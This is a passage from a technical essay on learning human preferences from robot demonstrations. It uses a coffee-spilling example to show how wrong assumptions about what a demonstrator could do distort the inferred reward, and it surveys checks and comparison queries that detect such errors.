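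One of their corrections gives more weight to a choice if the chooser was unlikely to face that choice set. This requires data on everything that links the person to the set, and every set must have some chance of reaching every kind of person. When they applied the correction to hotel bookings on Expedia, they estimated that high prices put customers off much less than the raw data implied. The site had probably been showing people hotels that already suited them, so they chose mainly on price. Their other correction includes the chooser's characteristics in the model of preferences, and works only if those characteristics fully account for what the person likes.

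Both corrections rely on a record of the options each person had. A robot watching a demonstration has no such record, so it can't tell which choices to give more weight. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) offers a compromise that could suit this case better. It lets the distribution of choice sets differ between broad types of people but assumes that, within a type, the set doesn't depend on how strong a person's preferences are. For the robot, the types might be experienced and new users, though the designer would still have to justify the assumption within each type.

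### Weights instead of membership

A trajectory may be difficult or easy to overlook without being impossible. The learner can represent this by giving each trajectory an availability weight ω(ξ) between 0 and 1:

P(ξ | θ) = ω(ξ) exp(β r_θ(ξ)) / Σ ω(ξ′) exp(β r_θ(ξ′))

A weight of 1 puts a trajectory fully in the choice set and a weight of 0 removes it.

The theory of rational inattention, in which using information takes effort, leads to a formula of this form. Xing derives it for someone who compares two options. Each option's weight is how often the person would choose it on average, before looking closely at this case, and β is higher when using information takes less effort. Xing studies pairwise comparisons, so applying the formula to demonstrations with a robot arm is an extrapolation. The weights also depend on the person's preferences, so we can't tell from a low weight alone whether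 the person rarely notices an option or has rarely wanted it.

Giving a trajectory a weight of one half is different from giving it a 50% chance of being available. Averaging over the limited and full sets with equal probability gave "upright" a posterior of 0.65. If the learner instead gives the three better trajectories a weight of 0.5 each and the other two a weight of 1, the posterior is 0.13. Under "upright", a level cup is exp(3.75) ≈ 42.5 times as likely to be chosen as the 75% spill at equal weights, so halving its weight has little effect. The learner would favour "upright" only if the weight on each of the three fell below about 0.055. Averaging suits a designer who doesn't know whether the user can do something at all, while weights suit one who knows that the user can do it but finds it hard.

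Having to infer the weights creates a serious problem. Since ω · exp(βr) equals exp(β(r + log ω / β)), a low weight has exactly the same effect as a lower reward. At β = 5, a weight of 0.01 is equivalent to spilling another 0.92 of a cup. The learner can therefore find weights that make any candidate reward reproduce the observed choices. For example, a user who wants the cup upright but can produce only the 75% and 100% spills will demonstrate the 75% spill 78% of the time and the 100% spill 22% of the time. A user who wants to spill would produce the same frequencies if the 100% spill had a weight of 0.082 and all spills below 75% had a weight of zero, so no number of demonstrations under the same conditions can distinguish the two users.

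Xing proves a similar result for comparisons. Any proposed reward and attention levels fit the data exactly under some set of default tendencies. Even if the defaults are all zero and each pair has its own attention level, any reward fits as long as it ranks the more popular option in each pair higher. The data then constrain the order of the options compared, but not how much their rewards differ.

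### "Could not" and "did not want to"

Choice sets with definite membership are less flexible than weights, but they leave much the same ambiguity. Consider three possible choice sets for the coffee user: a limited one in which they cannot spill less than 75%, another in which they cannot spill more than 75%, and the full set. The probability of a 75% spill under each combination is:

| What the user can do | Wants the cup upright | Wants to spill |
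|---|---|---|
| Cannot spill less than 75% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Cannot spill more than 75% | 0.017 | 0.72 |
| Can produce all five | 0.017 | 0.20 |

In the two best explanations, the user either wants the coffee in the cup and can't keep it there, or wants it out and can't tip the cup any further. The odds between these explanations are 52 to 48 after one demonstration, and ten identical demonstrations would raise them to only 69 to 31.

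Even that small advantage comes from the size of the choice set, not from what the user wants. The first explanation leaves two trajectories in the choice set and the second leaves four, so a noisy user has more ways to do something else under the second. If the user who wants to spill could produce only the 50% and 75% spills, the probabilities would be equal.

If the three choice sets are equally likely whatever the user wants, the posterior for "upright" is 0.41. With only the first and third sets, it was 0.65. The posterior fell, even though the demonstration is the same, because the designer added another way a person might be limited.

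Varied demonstrations help to some extent. One complete spill would rule out the second row of the table, and one 50% spill would rule out the first. But a learner that allows for difficulty as well as impossibility can keep either reward by adjusting the weights. To tell the two rewards apart, it needs either prior knowledge, such as that the user has a tremor, or demonstrations under new conditions, such as with an easier controller.

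*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this limit. It describes a person by a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. A noisily rational person with a particular choice set is one kind of planner, and somebody who always does the opposite of what they want is another. The paper's first theorem is that for every reward and every pattern of behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour, as a noisily rational person does when their choice set contains only the demonstration.

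The theorem assumes that the learner knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every state, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a shortage of data. It also assumes that the learner places no restrictions on the planner, so it doesn't apply directly to a learner that considers only noisily rational people with a few possible choice sets. Such a learner can sometimes find the right reward because of these restrictions, but it can't confirm from the demonstrations that the restrictions are correct.

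Choosing the simplest explanation can fail to identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit, or that they want only to do exactly what they did. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a person competently pursues their goals is about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and always fail.

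These results also assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning it can briefly express operations such as reversing a reward. Without this assumption, one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complicated than the useless ones. Their evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational makes the conjecture plausible.

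They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. For the coffee user, an obvious assumption is that few people want to pour their coffee over the table. If the learner starts with a 95% probability on "upright" and equal probabilities on the three choice sets, a 75% spill lowers the probability of "upright" to 93%, so the learner still gets the right answer, but almost entirely because of its prior.

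## Checking an assumed choice set

Demonstrations alone can't show whether a person is unable or unwilling to do something, but they can show that some assumed choice sets are wrong. The checks below start with those that need no new data. Researchers have tested some of these checks, mostly on related errors, while others follow only from the model.

### A demonstration outside the set

Suppose the learner assumes that the coffee user can produce only the 75% and 100% spills, and the user then spills 50%. The assumed set is certainly too small, but a program may not detect this. At β = 5, it would divide exp(−2.5) by the sum over the two listed trajectories and get a "probability" of 2.7 under "upright". The program therefore has to check explicitly whether the demonstration is in the set. For a robot arm, whose user never repeats a listed motion exactly, this means checking whether the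 demonstration's features lie outside the range of features in the set.

Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot revert to a safe baseline policy. This protects the user from a robot acting on a bad model, but it discards a demonstration that strongly supports "upright". Jonnavittula and Losey instead add the demonstration to the choice set, which keeps the evidence but assumes that nothing else was missing from the set.

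Adding a trajectory to the choice set can also change what the earlier demonstrations mean. After three 75% spills, the learner with the two-trajectory set gives "upright" a probability of 0.98. If the 50% spill was available all along, those three spills are no longer evidence for either reward, and the probability after the fourth demonstration is 0.92. If the user has only just learned to spill 50%, the old set still applies to the earlier demonstrations, and the probability rises to 0.998. A designer should therefore find out which case applies before recomputing, and the robot can follow the safe policy in the meantime. Neither adding the trajectory nor following the safe policy has been tested experimentally, since Freedman and colleagues excluded these cases and Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm puts every demonstration in the set from the start.

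This check finds only sets that are too small. A learner that assumes all five trajectories will pass it whatever the user does.

### A fitted β near zero

If no candidate reward explains the demonstrations well, the best-fitting β will be low for all of them. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) treat this as a warning that the robot's features omit something the person cares about. Their learner keeps a joint posterior over θ and β, with the length of θ fixed at 1, and gives the warning if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

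They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct reward with a high β. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every reward.

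The warning failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body then also avoided the laptop, and the learner confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. A single demonstration was also hard to interpret when people tried to keep the cup near the table. The best path under the robot's feature drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Given all 12 demonstrations, the learner found the right reward.

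These experiments tested for missing features, not for wrong choice sets. The coffee example shows how the same method would handle a wrong set. Suppose 80% of the user's demonstrations spill 75% and the rest spill everything:

| Assumed choice set | Best β for "upright" | Best β for "spill" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 100% (the true set) | 5.5 | 0 |
| 50%, 75% and 100% | 0 | 1.2 |
| All five trajectories | 0 | 2.9 |

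With all five trajectories, any β above 0 makes "upright" fit worse. But the check flags a choice set only if β is low for every reward, and "spill" fits with a β of 2.9. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag the set with one impossible trajectory but not the set with three, although the second set has the larger error. The check works better if the designer already doubts that anyone wants to spill coffee, because a β of 0 for the only believable reward is then a clear warning.

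A high β doesn't show that the assumed choice set is right. If the set contains only the demonstration and worse variants, the best-fitting β grows without limit. A low β can come from a wrong choice set, but also from a missing feature or a careless demonstrator.

Bobu and colleagues apply the idea to physical corrections too, where a person pushes the moving arm. They estimate

β̂ = d / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

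where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features in the same way, d is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. In a study with 12 people, a robot that learned less from corrections with a low β̂ had significantly lower regret when the corrections concerned a feature it lacked, and did about as well as the standard method otherwise. However, the formula assumes that the person could have made the smallest push. Someone with a tremor would get a low β̂ for a correction they fully intended, and the robot would learn little from it.

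Giving each feature its own β can narrow down the problem. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat a feature that varies widely between demonstrations as one the person may not have attended to. This method would miss the coffee user's limitation, because a physical limit can make behaviour as consistent as a strong preference does. The user's spills have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for random choice among the five trajectories, so the learner would conclude that the user was controlling the spill carefully.

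### Trajectories that the model predicts but nobody produces

A designer can also compare the fitted model's predictions with the demonstrations. With all five trajectories and the same demonstrations, the best fit is "spill" with β ≈ 2.9. It gives these frequencies:

| Spill | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 21% | 0% |
| 75% | 26% | 80% |
| 100% | 53% | 20% |

If the model were right, the chance of seeing no spill of 50% or less would be about 9% in ten demonstrations and under 1% in twenty. Jonnavittula and Losey's participants gave only three to five demonstrations per task, for which the chance is between 30% and 49%, so the designer could have concluded little from the absence of such spills alone.

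The excess of 75% spills is a stronger sign, because the model gives a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 to seeing eight or more in ten demonstrations. A designer should decide in advance which frequencies to compare, since some pattern will look surprising in almost any small sample.

This check is sensitive only to trajectories that should appear fairly often under the fitted model. If a trajectory has a much lower estimated reward than the others, a noisily rational user would rarely choose it anyway, so its absence is weak evidence that the user couldn't produce it.

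Comparing predicted and observed frequencies can't prove the set right or wrong. A wrong set can still match well, since a user who wants to spill but can't tip the cup any further could also produce nothing but 75% spills. A poor match could also come from a missing feature or several near-copies of one trajectory, which can distort the predicted frequencies.

### Rerunning the inference with other sets

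The designer can repeat the inference with several plausible choice sets and report how much the answer changes. For one 75% spill, the probability of "upright" is 0.78 with the true set and 0.08 with all five trajectories. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide that the conclusion depends on what the designer assumes about the user's abilities.

Jonnavittula and Losey did something close to this in their user study, running the same demonstrations through three methods that assumed different choice sets. The inferred rewards differed. But the researchers were comparing the methods and knew the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well a designer who didn't know it could use disagreement to detect a problem. Redrawing a random sample of trajectories, as in the LESS experiment with the robot arm, instead measures the effect of sampling from one assumed set, and every sample may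 share that set's mistakes.

Changing the set one trajectory at a time can make the inferred preference look more robust than it is. Removing any one of the five trajectories other than the demonstration leaves the probability of "upright" between 0.02 and 0.22, so "spill" is still preferred. But removing the 0% and 25% spills together makes the two rewards equally likely, and removing the 50% spill as well, as the user's real limitation does, reverses the preference. Each alternative set should therefore represent a specific limitation, such as a tremor or a joystick that can't rotate the cup, and leave out every trajectory that limitation rules out.

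When the sets disagree, the robot still needs a rule for how to act. One cautious-sounding rule is to choose the trajectory with the smallest worst-case expected regret across the sets, measured against the best trajectory under each reward. With the true set and the set of all five, the robot would spill half the cup, a compromise that isn't the best outcome under either reward.

### Moving the limit

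The remaining checks need new evidence. The simplest is to ask the user to keep the cup as level as possible. Since the goal is then known, the result is evidence about ability. At β = 5, a user who could produce all five trajectories would produce the 75% spill in 1.7% of attempts, while a user limited to the 75% and 100% spills would produce it in 78%. A single 75% spill therefore favours the limited set by 46 to 1.

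This test can't show which options the person considered earlier. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the demonstrator who thinks only of paths ending at the goal could easily stop elsewhere if asked. The learner would correctly infer that the demonstrator could do so, but might then wrongly treat stopping elsewhere as an option the demonstrator had rejected.

Giving the user a better controller or more practice tests ability and preference together. Suppose a new controller makes all five trajectories possible. A user who wants the cup upright would then spill half the cup or less 98% of the time, while a user who wants to spill would spill that little 8% of the time. But another 75% spill would be ambiguous, because the new controller may not have removed the difficulty. Asking the user to keep the cup level first helps establish that the controller works for them. These percentages, too,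 are calculated from the model alone.

Asking for more demonstrations with the same controls suits a person who was inattentive better than one who was unable to give a good demonstration. When Merker and colleagues' robot is unsure about a feature, it names the feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. In their test, 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug by moving the arm by hand. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while asking for demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018 and showing the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

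Much of that advantage came from the learner giving the named feature a higher β in the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. For the coffee user, this weighting could make the error worse, because they would spill 75% again and the learner would now assume they were concentrating on the spill. With all five trajectories in the choice set and β raised to 20, that second demonstration alone would reduce the probability of "upright" from 0.5 to about 0.00005.

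A direct comparison avoids the problem because the person doesn't have to perform either option. The robot could show a level cup and a complete spill and ask which is better. At β = 5, someone who wants the cup upright would choose the level cup 99.3% of the time.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses both the pair of trajectories and the environment in which to show them. It samples different rewards from its current posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair whose comparison should reduce uncertainty about the reward most. An outer search repeats this for different environments, for example with objects moved around a table or grass replaced by gravel. In simulations and a user study, the system inferred rewards more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. These comparisons don't depend on what a demonstrator could have done, although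 the system was not designed to test choice sets.

The posterior used to generate the questions must not already contain the error. After three 75% spills interpreted with all five trajectories in the choice set, "upright" has a probability of about 0.0006. A hundred rewards sampled from that posterior would include "upright" only about 5% of the time, so the system would rarely ask the question that could correct the error. Tung and colleagues avoid this by starting from a uniform prior. A designer who suspects the choice set is wrong should do the same and leave the demonstrations out when selecting questions.

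Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, which is a reason to vary the environment. They also find that with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow down the reward more than comparisons do. Demonstrations have this advantage because each one counts as better than many alternatives at once. If the demonstrator didn't have those alternatives, many of the resulting constraints are false, so comparisons are safer when the choice set is in doubt.

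Comparing incomplete clips introduces another source of error. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people with the same reward, only one of whom believes that the robot can move through walls. They may judge an unfinished path differently because they expect different things to happen next. A model that includes those expectations recovered the same reward from both people's choices. For the coffee task, it is easier to show each pass to the end, including how much coffee is left, and make sure the person has noticed the difference.

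### When the checks disagree

A passed check shouldn't outweigh a failed one, because each check can pass even when the assumed choice set is wrong. If β is plausible but the predicted frequencies are far from the observed ones, the designer should give more weight to the mismatch, since the learner chose β to make the data as likely as possible. If the predictions fail under every plausible set, a missing feature is a more likely cause than a wrong choice set. If several sets predict the demonstrations well but imply different rewards, more demonstrations under the same conditions are unlikely to help, and the designer should try to change the limit on the demonstrator's choices or ask for a comparison.

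If a comparison contradicts the demonstrations, the comparison is usually better evidence about preference, because its options are known. Adding it to the posterior from the demonstrations may not be enough. If the robot has seen three 75% spills and assumed that all five trajectories were available, a choice of the level cup over the complete spill raises the probability of "upright" only to 0.08. The designer should set the demonstrations aside, infer the reward from comparisons, and use that reward to work out what the person could do. Until then, the robot can leave the cup on the table, where the user can still choose either outcome.
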